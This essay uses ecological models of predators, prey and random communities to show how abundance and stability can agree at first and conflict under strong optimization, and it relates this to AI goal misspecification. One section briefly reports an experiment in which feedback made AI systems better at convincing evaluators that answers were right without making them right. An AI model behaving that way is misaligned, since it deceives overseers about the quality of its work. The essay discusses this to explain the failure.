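# Abundance and stability as conflicting goals: what ecology shows about open-ended objectives for optimizers

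## How two goals can agree at first and conflict later

People often set abundance and stability together as goals for a living system such as a fishery, a forest or a grassland. Abundance is how much there is of what people want, whether individuals, biomass, catch or services. Stability is, loosely, the system's capacity to stay as it is or recover after a disturbance. An instruction to keep an ecosystem abundant and stable sounds like a single goal, and over a modest range the two often improve together. Giving extra hay to a starving deer herd increases its numbers and makes it more likely to survive a bad winter. Ten times as much hay may increase its numbers again, but the herd is then far larger than the land can feed, and one missed delivery can kill most of it.

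How far an intervention goes depends on who or what carries out the instruction. A warden with a small budget tries a few changes, keeps the ones that help, and probably stops while more hay still improves both abundance and stability. A powerful automated planner with the same instruction could compare thousands of feeding plans, bring in supplies on any scale, remove the predators, and continue as long as its score rose. The phrase "abundant and stable" doesn't specify how much stability to give up for another thousand deer. Somebody has to turn the phrase into a formula, which sets that tradeoff even if its author never considered it because no herd they had seen required one.

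### Optimizers and open-ended goals

An optimizer is any process that searches for the settings or actions that score highest on an objective. It may be a computer program, an AI agent, or a management agency that revises its harvest rules every year. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). A person did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would hold water.

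Optimization strength is how widely and thoroughly the optimizer searches, and how far it can move the system from where it began. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) formalizes the search part by keeping only the fraction α of candidates with the highest scores and letting α shrink toward zero. Landing in the best millionth of candidates takes far more optimization than landing in the best half. An agency that can calculate the perfect harvest is still a weak optimizer if it may change quotas by only 5% a year.

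An open-ended goal has no stated point at which enough has been achieved. "Keep the pond full of life" is open-ended, whereas "raise the pond to the two-metre mark" is complete once the water reaches the mark. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same distinction between orders that a bounded effort can complete and goals that are "more and more fulfillable using more and more effort". Both goals in "abundant and stable" are open-ended as worded.

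### Abundance and diversity

Diversity is how many kinds there are and how evenly they are represented. A lake with a thousand fish spread evenly over twenty species is much more diverse than a lake with a million fish of one species, though it has far fewer fish. Much of the ecological research on stability concerns the number of species, and a finding that more species make a system steadier doesn't directly show what adding biomass would do. Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* that there is no general rule even for diversity, because its relationship with stability differs from one kind of stability to another.

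### What "stable" can mean

In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 different stability concepts used by ecologists and judged the bare term "stability" "so ambiguous as to be useless". They ask anyone who makes a claim about stability to name the property they mean, the variable, level of description, reference state, disturbance, and scales of space and time.

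In *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability*, Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues (2016) searched the targets and mission statements of 42 international agreements, organisations and agencies, and found "sustain" or "sustainability" in 25 of them. They single out a United Nations target that asks countries to manage marine and coastal ecosystems sustainably and strengthen their resilience, and say that no part of it is measurable.

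In a 1984 review, the ecologist Stuart Pimm gave the classic list of five components of stability: whether a system returns to equilibrium, how fast it returns, how much it varies, how long it persists and how well it resists disturbance. If we combine the two about return and add a later one that policymakers favour, we get five meanings worth distinguishing.

- *Return rate* is how fast a system goes back to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Close to equilibrium, a displacement typically shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt), where t is time and r is the return rate. With r = 0.5 per year, nine tenths of the displacement has gone after about 4.6 years. If r is zero or below, the system does not return.
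- *Temporal stability* is the average of a quantity over time divided by its standard deviation. Biomass that averages 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes scores 5.
- *Resistance* is how little a system changes when something disturbs it, for instance the share of its biomass that remains after a drought.
- *Persistence* is how long a system keeps the same state. For a community of species, this usually means how long it goes without losing any of them.
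- *Staying within one regime* means returning to the former equilibrium after a shock instead of settling into a different one. The ecologist C. S. Holling introduced this idea in 1973 under the name "resilience", the word Pimm used for speed of return. A limit beyond which the system cannot return directly is a tipping point. Donohue and colleagues caution that some ecosystems may have tipping points but that nothing suggests all do.

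A system can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another, because the senses concern different quantities, sizes of shock and stretches of time. For example, a meadow's total biomass may be resistant to a drought that kills off several of its species. Donohue and colleagues note that changes in which species are present may even help sustain plant production.

The size of the shock matters for a different reason. *Return times and resilience*, a mathematical note on Pimm's and Holling's meanings of resilience, starts from a model with one equilibrium, in which the time needed to reverse a given fraction of a displacement is the same whatever its size. If the model also has an unstable equilibrium, that time depends on the size of the shock. The system may recover quickly from small shocks, slowly from a shock that carries it near the unstable point, and never from one that carries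 it past. Measuring only the return rate after small shocks would not reveal this.

In *Biodiversity increases and decreases ecosystem stability*, Pennekamp, Pontarp and colleagues (2018) found that adding species can increase one kind of stability while reducing another. They set up 690 microbial communities of one to six competing species that feed on bacteria, kept each at one of six temperatures, and sampled them 19 times over 40 days. Communities with more species had steadier total biomass over time, but they also lost more biomass for each degree of warming. Among communities with the same number of species, however, the steadier ones tended to lose less biomass for each degree of warming. Such opposition between kinds of stability is uncommon in published studies. Pennekamp and colleagues found it in 3 of the 30 comparisons they assembled, while 7 showed the two kinds rising together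 and 20 showed no relationship, though they suspect that researchers have overlooked some cases of opposition.

The way two goals are defined can also create a trade-off or an agreement between them. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast seasonal growth promotes regional stability by strengthening local temporal stability*, used satellite estimates of plant production in Inner Mongolian grasslands from 2000 to 2018 and found a persistent trade-off between resistance to drought and recovery after it. They defined resistance as normal production divided by the drought loss, and recovery as the drought loss divided by the gap that remained a year later. A bigger loss therefore lowers the resistance score and, for the same remaining gap, raises the recovery score, so some of the trade-off comes from the definitions themselves.

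They also found that faster growth improved temporal stability mainly by raising average production. Temporal stability is average production divided by the size of its swings over time, so an optimizer that aims for both abundance and temporal stability can improve both by raising the average, even if the swings stay as large as before.

### A worked example

Suppose a setting x, which could be the amount of feed, runs from 0 to 1. Abundance is x, and stability is x(1.2 − x).

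| Setting x | Abundance | Stability | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Abundance and stability both improve until x = 0.6, where the slope of the stability curve, 1.2 − 2x, reaches zero. This is the turning point, beyond which improving one goal worsens the other. Between x = 0.6 and x = 1, abundance gains 0.40 and stability loses 0.16, so their plain sum keeps growing. The sum is highest at x = 1, where stability has fallen from 0.36 to 0.20, the same as at x = 0.2. Abundance and stability are in hidden conflict here, meaning that they improve together over the range already tried and trade off beyond it.

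Optimization theory describes this trade-off with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no change can improve one goal without worsening another. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025) states this definition for any number of goals. Here the frontier runs from x = 0.6 to x = 1, because at any setting below 0.6, a slightly higher x would improve both goals. An optimizer that maximizes any positively weighted sum of the two goals ends up somewhere on the frontier.

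The optimizer's final setting depends on the weights. If the score is abundance plus k times stability, the best setting is x = 0.6 + 1/(2k), or x = 1 when that figure is larger than 1. With equal weights, the best setting is x = 1. It falls below 1 only when stability has more than 1.25 times the weight of abundance, and at k = 5 it is 0.7. Below the turning point, the choice of k doesn't matter, because a higher x is better for every positive k. Someone whose records all come from that range has had no reason to choose k carefully.

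Those records would show only agreement. Across the seven settings from 0 to 0.6, the correlation between abundance and stability is 0.96. Exact readings would hint at the later conflict, since each step adds less stability than the one before (0.11, then 0.09, down to 0.01), but ordinary noise in field data could easily hide this. Correlation can miss the conflict even when the data cover it. Across all eleven settings from 0 to 1, it is still 0.58. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) grades the conflict in its test problems by the shape of the Pareto frontier, on the ground that correlation is often not enough.

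The formula for stability is invented, and some pairs of goals have no turning point within the available range. If the formula were x(2.5 − x) instead, stability would rise all the way to x = 1. *Automated Discovery of Metainterfaces with Tailored Friction Laws* (2026) describes an engineering case that shows both situations, a computer search for surface designs that would produce a chosen friction law. For some target laws, two design objectives could both come close to perfect. For more demanding targets, no design came close to perfect on both, and among the best designs a gain on one objective meant a loss on the other.

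### Conflict, mismeasurement and failure to follow a goal

In the worked example, stability falls even though the objective includes both goals, both are measured correctly, and the optimizer does exactly what the score rewards. Other faults can cause a similar fall, but they need different fixes.

One problem is a badly measured goal. If the warden counts deer at the feeding station, a planner can raise the count by luring deer from the next valley. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for objectives that are imperfect stand-ins for what a person intended. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making them right more often. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, describes the same kind of problem.

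A score can also leave out a goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the score. Total value rises for a while and then drops, as the optimizer shifts resources away from the two omitted qualities. With all four in the score, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. With only two, the optimizer moves toward about 7.1 of each while the others fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is about 14.1. The rise and fall look much like a hidden conflict, but the designers can fix the problem by adding the missing goals to the score. That fix isn't available in the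 deer example, where both goals are already in the score.

An agent may also fail to follow a goal that its designers stated correctly. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "goal misgeneralisation". Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for a related gap between the training objective and the objective a trained system pursues. Training with the coin in many places might well fix this agent's behavior, but an agent that perfectly maximized abundance plus stability would still go to x = 1.

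A hidden conflict can be just another misspecification, with the error in the weights, if the person has definite weights in mind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that better optimization produces more value when the objective captures everything the person wants. If the person really wants to maximize the plain sum, then x = 1 is the right answer and the lost stability is acceptable. But people who ask for an ecosystem to be abundant and stable may well not have decided how much stability they would give up for more abundance. Until they face the choice, there may be no true value of k, and neither better instruments nor a more obedient agent will supply one.

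In practice, the faults occur together. Maier and colleagues argue that no trained model fully satisfies its objective and that no formal objective fully captures what its designers meant. An AI system that manages a reserve could therefore have both faults, as well as a hidden conflict between its goals. To tell them apart, an investigator can correct the measurements, confirm that the agent is following the score, and then raise abundance again. If stability still falls, the conflict lies in the ecosystem.

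## A predator and its prey given more food

Two species are enough to produce a conflict between abundance and stability. In *Paradox of enrichment*, the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig (1971) analysed six mathematical models of a predator and its prey. In all six, the predators competed only by eating the same prey, and adding nutrients or energy tended to destroy the steady state. Rosenzweig warned that people who enrich an ecosystem to get more food from it run a real risk of "decimation of the food species that are wanted in greater abundance".

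Ecologists call this result the paradox of enrichment. *The stability of ecosystems* (Roy and Chattopadhyay, 2007) describes two uses of the phrase. Rosenzweig meant that an apparent benefit to populations can wipe them out. Later authors often mean the mismatch between the models, which predict instability, and real ecosystems, which seldom show it.

### The model

The usual model for studying the paradox is the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model. *Hopf bifurcation in a predator-prey model*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives it in the form used here, apart from the letters. N is the density of prey and P the density of predators:

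dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K) − aNP/(1 + ahN)

dP/dt = caNP/(1 + ahN) − mP

The term gN(1 − N/K) is how fast the prey population grows without predators. When prey are scarce, they multiply at rate g. Growth slows to zero as their number, N, approaches the carrying capacity K, the population that the resources can support when nothing else limits it. Giving the prey more food raises K, so K is the setting a manager controls.

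The term aNP/(1 + ahN) is the rate at which predators eat prey. The attack rate a measures how quickly a searching predator finds prey, and the handling time h is how long it spends on each one. A predator surrounded by prey spends nearly all its time handling them, so it can never eat more than 1/h prey per unit of time. In the second equation, c is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate.

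Now let g, a, h and c all equal 1 and let m be 0.5. The predator population is steady when births match deaths, which requires N/(1 + N) = 0.5, so the prey equilibrium is N = 1. This doesn't depend on K, so giving the prey more food doesn't change their equilibrium. The predators eat the extra prey and become more numerous. The predator equilibrium is P = 2(1 − 1/K), which rises from zero at K = 1 towards 2 as K increases. Abundance in this example means the number of predators, as it might for a manager who wants more of a large fish that eats smaller ones.

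### Why more food weakens the equilibrium

Suppose a few extra prey arrive while both populations are at equilibrium. Crowding lowers growth per head by 1/K for each unit of extra prey, which pushes the population back down. But each individual's risk of being eaten also falls, because the predators are already busy handling what they catch and so spread their kills over more prey. This raises growth per head by P/(1 + N)² per unit, which equals (1 − 1/K)/2 at equilibrium.

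At K = 2, crowding has a strength of 0.5 and dilution 0.25, so crowding outweighs dilution. At K = 3, both are one third. At K = 5, crowding falls to 0.2 and dilution rises to 0.4. More food weakens the crowding that kept the prey in check. It also supports more predators, and the extra prey can dilute their attacks.

The return rate depends on the predators' response as well. Close to equilibrium, a disturbance changes in proportion to e^(λt), where λ solves

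λ² + Bλ + D = 0, with B = (3 − K)/(2K) and D = (1 − 1/K)/4.

B is the strength of crowding minus the strength of dilution, and D is the strength of the feedback through the predators. The slower-decaying of the two solutions sets the return rate.

| Carrying capacity K | Prey equilibrium | Predator equilibrium | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1.43 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
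| 2.5 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.06 |

Just above K = 1, the predators barely find enough to eat, so they recover slowly after a setback. More food speeds their recovery, and the return rate peaks at about K = 1.43. Beyond that, the populations overshoot, because a surplus of prey produces a surplus of predators that outlasts the extra prey and drives the prey below equilibrium. The return rate in this range is B/2, or (3 − K)/(4K), which falls as K rises. The swings take about 18 units of time to shrink to a tenth of their size at K = 2, and about 46 at K = 2.5.

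The two goals therefore agree below K = 1.43 and conflict above it. Records from the lower range would not reveal the coming conflict. In the feeding example, shrinking gains in stability hinted at it, but here the gains grow until shortly before the return rate starts to fall. The rate is 0.03 at K = 1.1, 0.06 at 1.2, 0.11 at 1.3 and 0.18 at 1.4.

When K is between 1.43 and 3, both species survive and their populations stay constant if undisturbed, so a manager who checked only for survival would find nothing wrong.

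The numbers depend on the parameters, but the order of events isn't specific to the values used here. With the different values in *Bridging Theories for Ecosystem Stability Through Structural Sensitivity Analysis of Ecological Models*, predators can establish themselves from K = 1.02, and the equilibrium gives way to cycles at K = 2.65.

### Cycles, troughs and averages

Above K = 3 the equilibrium still exists, but the populations spiral away from it and settle into a repeating cycle. Mathematicians call this change a Hopf bifurcation. While predators are scarce, the prey multiply almost to their carrying capacity. The predators then multiply in turn and eat the prey down to very low numbers. Most of the predators starve, and the prey begin to recover.

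The troughs become extremely deep as K grows. Lundström and Söderbacka (2023), in *Estimates of size of cycle in a predator-prey system II*, proved upper and lower limits for the peaks and troughs in rich environments. For the worked example at K = 20, their formulas give a peak above 16 and a trough below 0.0002 for the prey, and a peak above 9 and a trough below 0.07 for the predators. In the equations, the prey can recover from any number above zero, but real animals come in whole numbers, and a cold week during a trough could kill the last few. Lundström and Söderbacka also conclude that such deep troughs could lead to extinction, though they add that real predators may get through a trough by eating something else.

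Once the populations cycle, the equilibrium values no longer describe average abundance. Over a full cycle the predators end where they began, so N/(1 + N) must still average 0.5. Because feeding levels off when prey are plentiful, a period with many prey makes up for less than an equally large shortage takes away. The prey must therefore average more than 1. For the predators, averaging the two equations over a cycle gives

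average P = 2(1 − average N/K).

The equilibrium formula has 1 in place of the average N, so the predators average less than their equilibrium value. For small cycles just above K = 3, the average N is approximately 1 + (K − 3)/2. At K = 3.1 that gives an average of about 1.32 predators, which is below both the 1.35 from the equilibrium formula and the 1.33 at K = 3. Just above K = 3, more food therefore reduces both abundance and stability, so there is no trade-off between them. An optimizer that scored each K by the equilibrium formula would still choose the larger K.

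### Laboratory systems that destabilized

Some of the earliest supporting experiments used *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, and its prey *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria. Luckinbill (1973), in *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, thickened the water with methyl cellulose so that the two met less often. Their populations oscillated more and more widely until *Didinium* died out, after two or three oscillations over 10 to 18 days according to Roy and Chattopadhyay. When Luckinbill supplied excess bacteria, *Paramecium* died out instead. When Luckinbill reduced the bacteria, the oscillations stayed roughly constant in size and both species survived.

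Luckinbill then tried giving the prey more room. In *The effects of space and enrichment on a predator-prey system* (1974), predators in a large volume of water reduced the prey to a low density but couldn't catch them all, and the oscillations died down. In the same large volume with abundant bacteria, the predators caught every one. In *Regulation, Stability, and Diversity in A Model Experimental Microcosm* (1979), which used a different prey, *Colpidium*, enrichment again wiped out the prey, and the predators starved.

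A 1979 experiment by Veilleux, described by Roy and Chattopadhyay, comes closest to the full sequence in the model. *Didinium* and *Paramecium* coexisted steadily at low nutrient concentrations. At intermediate concentrations their populations cycled, and the size of the swings depended on the nutrient level. At high concentrations they couldn't coexist.

In *Crossing the Hopf Bifurcation in a Live Predator-Prey System*, Fussmann, Ellner and colleagues (2000) studied rotifers, microscopic many-celled animals whose fertility declines with age, feeding on green algae that needed nitrogen to grow. The researchers ran 18 trials, each lasting 16 to 120 days, in 380-millilitre vessels with a continuous flow of fresh nutrient solution. They varied the nitrogen concentration and the dilution rate, which is the fraction of the vessel's volume replaced each day.

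In the 14 trials at 80 micromoles of nitrogen per litre, both species survived. Their populations held steady at very low and very high dilution rates and cycled in between. In the other four trials, at 514 micromoles per litre, the rotifers grazed the algae down to very low densities and then died out. Comparing nitrogen levels is the better test of enrichment, because a higher dilution rate brings in more nutrients but also washes out more animals, though the comparison covers only two levels. The model of Fussmann and colleagues predicted whether a vessel would hold steady, cycle or lose its predators, with some error in where the changes occurred. The cycles lasted longer than the model predicted.

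Predator and prey populations can cycle without going extinct. In *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*, Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) report that laboratory cultures of planktonic predators and prey oscillated for up to about 50 cycles, or roughly 300 predator generations. A loss of equilibrium is therefore a weaker warning of extinction than a population trough close to zero.

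### *Daphnia* and algae in nutrient-rich water

In lakes, *Daphnia*, a small crustacean, can hold edible algae far below the level that nutrients would allow. The model behind the paradox predicts severe cycles in this situation. McCauley and Murdoch (1990), in *Predator–prey dynamics in environments rich and poor in nutrients*, looked for those cycles in field populations and in tanks, and didn't find them. Roy and Chattopadhyay recount that McCauley and Murdoch stocked nutrient-poor and nutrient-rich tanks with *Daphnia* and algae from the field, and that the added nutrients had no effect on the size of the *Daphnia* cycles.

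Murdoch, Nisbet and colleagues (1998), in *Plankton Abundance and Dynamics Across Nutrient Levels*, fitted the same kind of model to measurements of how individual *Daphnia* feed, grow and die. Their model predicts that the equilibrium becomes unstable at a carrying capacity of about 0.26 milligrams of algal carbon per litre, but real populations remain stable up to at least 3. At a carrying capacity of 0.5, the model predicts algal peaks 2,500 times as high as the troughs, and at 1, a billion times as high. When real populations cycle, the peaks are two to four times as high as the troughs, and each cycle lasts about a month. McCauley and Murdoch attribute these cycles to the time that *Daphnia* take to develop.

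*Daphnia* controlled the algae in tanks at Santa Barbara, keeping algal biomass at about 1% of the density it reached without them. The tanks were very rich in nutrients, their populations were stable, and almost nothing preyed on the *Daphnia*.

Roy and Chattopadhyay also describe a 1999 experiment that did produce large cycles in enriched *Daphnia*–algae systems. The populations could switch between these cycles and a stable state. Producing resting eggs and living among algae that *Daphnia* can't eat both seemed to dampen the cycles. So *Daphnia* populations can cycle as predicted, but something in most lakes prevents it.

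### Why enriched systems often stay stable

One possible explanation for the stability is inedible prey. Across more than 100 lakes, according to Murdoch and colleagues, a tenfold rise in phosphorus goes with a sixfold rise in inedible algae but only a 1.8-fold rise in edible algae. If the inedible kinds take up most of the added nutrients, the carrying capacity for edible algae may hardly change. In the worked example, K would stay near 1.43 while the manager keeps adding food. But the Santa Barbara tanks contained no inedible algae and were stable anyway. Murdoch and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tanks were unusual in some way or the explanation needs replacing.

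The researchers could rule out a different role for inedible algae, which is that they clog the filters *Daphnia* feed with. Clogging does stabilize the model. But if it is strong enough to do so at a carrying capacity of 3, the equations give about 0.58 milligrams of edible algae per litre, more than ten times the concentration of about 0.05 in the Santa Barbara tanks.

Predator interference failed the same test. If crowded *Daphnia* get in one another's way, each eats less, which limits the predators before they exhaust the prey. Murdoch and colleagues found no evidence of such interference in real *Daphnia*, and the model with interference predicted too many algae at high nutrient levels, though it came closer than the others. They also rejected the idea that *Daphnia* die faster in richer water or in denser populations. That would require death rates of at least 0.25 per day, but they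 found rates near 0.03 in rich, stable systems.

Other predator species can limit their own numbers. Roy and Chattopadhyay cite a 1998 experiment by Kirk in which enrichment made a rotifer population less variable, the opposite of Rosenzweig's result. The rotifers produced a substance that poisoned their own kind, so crowding slowed their growth and reduced their survival.

Ratio-dependent feeding, a more radical proposal, changes the basic assumption about how predators eat. In the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model, a predator's intake depends only on the density of prey. Arditi and Ginzburg argued in 1989 that over the longer periods in which populations change, intake should depend on the number of prey per predator. In the worked example, this replaces N/(1 + N) with N/(P + N). Both populations then settle at K/2, and the return rate is 0.25 at every K. Doubling K doubles both populations without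 changing the dynamics, so there is no turning point and no conflict between abundance and stability.

Whether the hidden conflict exists may thus depend on one term in the equations. Murdoch and colleagues think ratio dependence is hard to justify from what is known about how animals feed. It also implies that prey increase in proportion to K, which fits poorly with the weak response of edible algae to phosphorus. Roy and Chattopadhyay are more sympathetic, noting that most other explanations add a complication suited to particular ecosystems, whereas ratio dependence only revises a starting assumption.

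Spatial separation could stabilize many systems. If predators exhaust the prey in some places while prey nearby escape, the whole population fluctuates less than any one part of it. Murdoch and colleagues suggested that this could happen even within a tank, since algal cells move so little, but they had no direct evidence. *Landscape heterogeneity buffers biodiversity of simulated meta-food-webs under global change through rescue*, a 2021 modelling study, describes another mechanism. Animals that emigrate from an over-enriched patch carry biomass away, which reduces the oscillations and can save the predator there from extinction.

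Experiments broadly favour the spatial explanation. According to *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation*, a 2022 review, the systems that nutrients destabilize generally have uniform environments, such as continuous-flow vessels, while most of those that stay stable have patchy ones. The well-mixed vessels of Fussmann and colleagues fit this pattern, but the Santa Barbara tanks fit it only if small-scale patchiness counts. Ratio-dependent feeding would also be enough to remove the paradox, according to the review, but it isn't necessary.

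Several of these mechanisms may operate together. Another is prey quality, because plants and algae grown in abundance can be poorer food. In the 2021 model from *Stoichiometric constraints modulate temperature and nutrient effects on biomass distribution and community*, limits on food quality reduced the fluctuations at high nutrient levels. They also made the consumers less likely to persist at low and high temperatures, which reduced another kind of stability.

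Fertilizer accounts for an estimated 30% to 50% of the rise in world crop yields since the mid-twentieth century, yet there is little sign that it has made harvests unstable. *Fertilizers Fuel, Insecticides Stabilize* (Srivastava, Rohr and Parshad, 2025) suggests that insecticides are the reason. The paper adds pest deaths from spraying to the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model, with parameters chosen for soybean and wheat with their aphids, and for cabbage with the diamondback moth. In all three cases, fertilizer raised yields and set off cycles, and a sufficiently effective insecticide stopped the cycles. Similarly, in the worked example, raising the predators' death rate from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the start of the cycles from K = 3 to about K = 5.7 and raises the prey equilibrium from 1 to 2.3. When the crop is what people want, killing its predators can therefore improve both abundance and stability.

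This shows only that insecticides could suppress the cycles, not that they do. Farmers also resow most of these crops, whereas the plants in the model have to regrow from whatever the pests left, and resowing alone might prevent the deep troughs. A direct test would compare yields over many seasons in fertilized fields with and without insecticide. The simulations suggest that timing matters. With an insecticide that killed 90% of aphids on the day of spraying and none afterwards, soybean yields stabilized if farmers sprayed when the aphid density reached 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, where 0.5 is the maximum. If they waited until it reached 0.4, the cycles continued.

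## Large communities of species assembled at random

Extra food can destabilize a community of two species. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May argued that adding species can also destabilize a community, even one of hundreds in which each pair interacts no more strongly than before. Most ecologists had believed that diversity made communities more stable. McCann, who reviewed the debate in 2000, traces this belief to repeated observations that greatly simplified communities on land fluctuate more violently than diverse ones.

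### More pathways for energy

MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, gave a reason for the older belief. He called a community stable if an abnormal abundance of one species has little effect on the others. Suppose that voles become unusually common. If many kinds of predator eat voles, each gets only a small share of the extra food, and if voles eat many kinds of plant, no single kind suffers much. If voles become scarce instead, predators with other prey can leave them alone without going hungry. The more routes energy can take through the food web, the less a change in one species disturbs the rest.

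MacArthur measured this choice of routes with the formula −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each route. A single food chain scores 0, and four equal routes score log 4, or about 1.39. He required the formula to give a higher value when a web has more links, so it isn't evidence that links make a community stable. That evidence has to come from reasoning like that in the vole example, which follows a disturbance only as far as the species' immediate neighbours and leaves out effects that travel on through the web and come back.

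MacArthur also described a trade-off in which varied diets make a community more stable, but a narrow diet makes an animal a more efficient feeder. He suggested that natural selection favours the greatest efficiency compatible with a necessary level of stability. The Arctic has so few species that even varied diets may not provide enough stability, and populations there vary considerably.

### The community matrix

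May's analysis includes feedback effects. It starts from S species at equilibrium and an S-by-S table, which ecologists call the community matrix. The number in row i and column j is the effect of a slight increase in species j on the growth rate of species i. It is positive if j is food for i, negative if j eats i or competes with it, and zero if j has no direct effect on i. The diagonal numbers are each species' effect on itself. May represents self-regulation by setting them all to −1, so that any species would return to equilibrium at a rate of 1 if the others had no effect on it.

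The eigenvalues of the matrix are the rates at which particular patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. For example, two competitors might each lower the other's growth rate by 0.5 per unit. If both are equally far above equilibrium, self-regulation and competition both push them down, and the disturbance shrinks at a rate of 1.5. If one is above equilibrium and the other equally far below, competition works against self-regulation, and the disturbance shrinks at only 0.5. The eigenvalues are therefore −1.5 and −0.5, and the return rate is 0.5. If the strength of competition were 1.2, the second eigenvalue would be +0.2, and any small lead of one species over the other would grow.

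With more species, some eigenvalues are usually complex numbers, which correspond to disturbances that oscillate. Their real parts still give the rate of growth or decay. The equilibrium is stable if every real part is negative, and the one closest to zero then sets the return rate.

### May's condition

A community of 400 species has 159,600 possible effects of one species on another, too many to measure, so May filled the matrix at random. Each effect is nonzero with probability C, the connectance. The nonzero effects average zero, so help and harm balance overall, and their standard deviation, σ, measures the typical strength of an interaction.

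Allesina and Tang (2015), in *The stability–complexity relationship at age 40*, derive May's result from a theorem about random matrices, the circular law.

1. Only a fraction C of the effects are nonzero, so the variance of an entry off the diagonal is Cσ².
2. According to the circular law, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix whose entries have mean 0 and variance v spread evenly over a disc centred on zero, with radius √(Sv). Here the radius is σ√(SC).
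3. Self-regulation puts −1 on the diagonal, which moves the whole disc one unit to the left. Its right edge is then at σ√(SC) − 1.

All the eigenvalues have negative real parts if the right edge is below zero, so a large community is almost certainly stable when

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side exceeds 1. The square root appears because the effects have random signs. Each species feels about SC others, and their pushes partly cancel, so the combined push grows with the square root of their number.

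Suppose that a tenth of the possible effects are nonzero (C = 0.1) and that σ = 0.2.

| Species S | Others affecting each species | σ√(SC) | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 250 | 25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 400 | 40 | 1.26 | −0.26 |

In May's model, the return rate falls from the beginning, so diversity and this kind of stability never improve together. A manager who introduced species one at a time and checked only whether the community recovered from small disturbances would see it recover at 240 species and fail to recover at 260. Measuring the speed of recovery would give a better warning of this threshold. The threshold is sharper in larger communities. In Allesina and Tang's simulations with 100, 250 and 500 species, larger communities went from almost always stable to almost always unstable over a smaller increase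 in σ.

The example keeps C and σ fixed as species arrive. If each species were instead affected by about ten others, however many arrived, SC would stay at about 10 and the left side at about 0.63. The circular law is less accurate for such sparse webs, but the limit clearly depends on how much species interact as well as on how many there are. May similarly concluded that species with many partners should interact with them weakly.

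### What the condition leaves open

May assumed that an equilibrium exists. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) points out that he didn't say how a community would reach it. Real communities lose species as they assemble, so the survivors may fit together better than a random selection would.

The condition also covers only small disturbances. A community that satisfies it may still fail to recover from a large shock. Allesina and Tang explain that a community that violates it need not collapse, since its populations could start to cycle, move to another equilibrium or lose a few species. They also describe a possible case where new species keep arriving and each arrival causes a few extinctions, which hold the community near the threshold. May's condition would then predict how many species the community contains.

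Nor does the condition concern total biomass, which field plots suggest diversity can steady even while individual species fluctuate.

Finally, real interactions aren't random. In May's matrices, a gazelle is as likely to eat a lion as the reverse. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats the model as a counterexample to the idea that complexity is enough to make a community stable. On this reading, rainforests are consistent with May's result, but something besides complexity keeps them stable, which May called the "devious strategies of nature".

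### Who interacts with whom

May suggested one such strategy, using earlier computer simulations. Random communities of 12 species with 15% connectance were almost never stable. When the species were divided into three groups of four, with the same average number of links but none between groups, 35% of the communities were stable.

*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) compares communities that have the same distribution of interaction strengths and differ only in how the effects are paired between species. With C = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and self-regulation of 1, communities with randomly paired effects exceed the stability limit at 41 species. That number rises to 303 if every interacting pair is a predator and its prey, and falls to 15 if half the pairs are competitors and the other half are species that help each other.

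The difference comes from feedback. More prey means more predators, which push the prey back down. With two competitors, a decline in one lets the other increase, which reduces the first further. Mutual help also amplifies a disturbance. The condition becomes σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the correlation between the effects two species have on each other. For the predator–prey communities ρ is about −0.64, and for the mixture of competition and mutual help it is about +0.64. These correlations would change the limit of 250 species in the earlier example to about 1,890 and 93, respectively.

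In the 2012 simulations, more realistic food webs were less stable than random predator–prey webs. At least half of the random webs were stable with up to 314 species, but that limit fell to 298 under one standard model of who eats whom and to 149 under another. *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (2015) argues that ignoring structure can make even small systems look less stable than they are, and that no single property, such as diversity, can predict stability on its own. The food-web results support the second point better than the first, since adding structure can raise or lower the limit.

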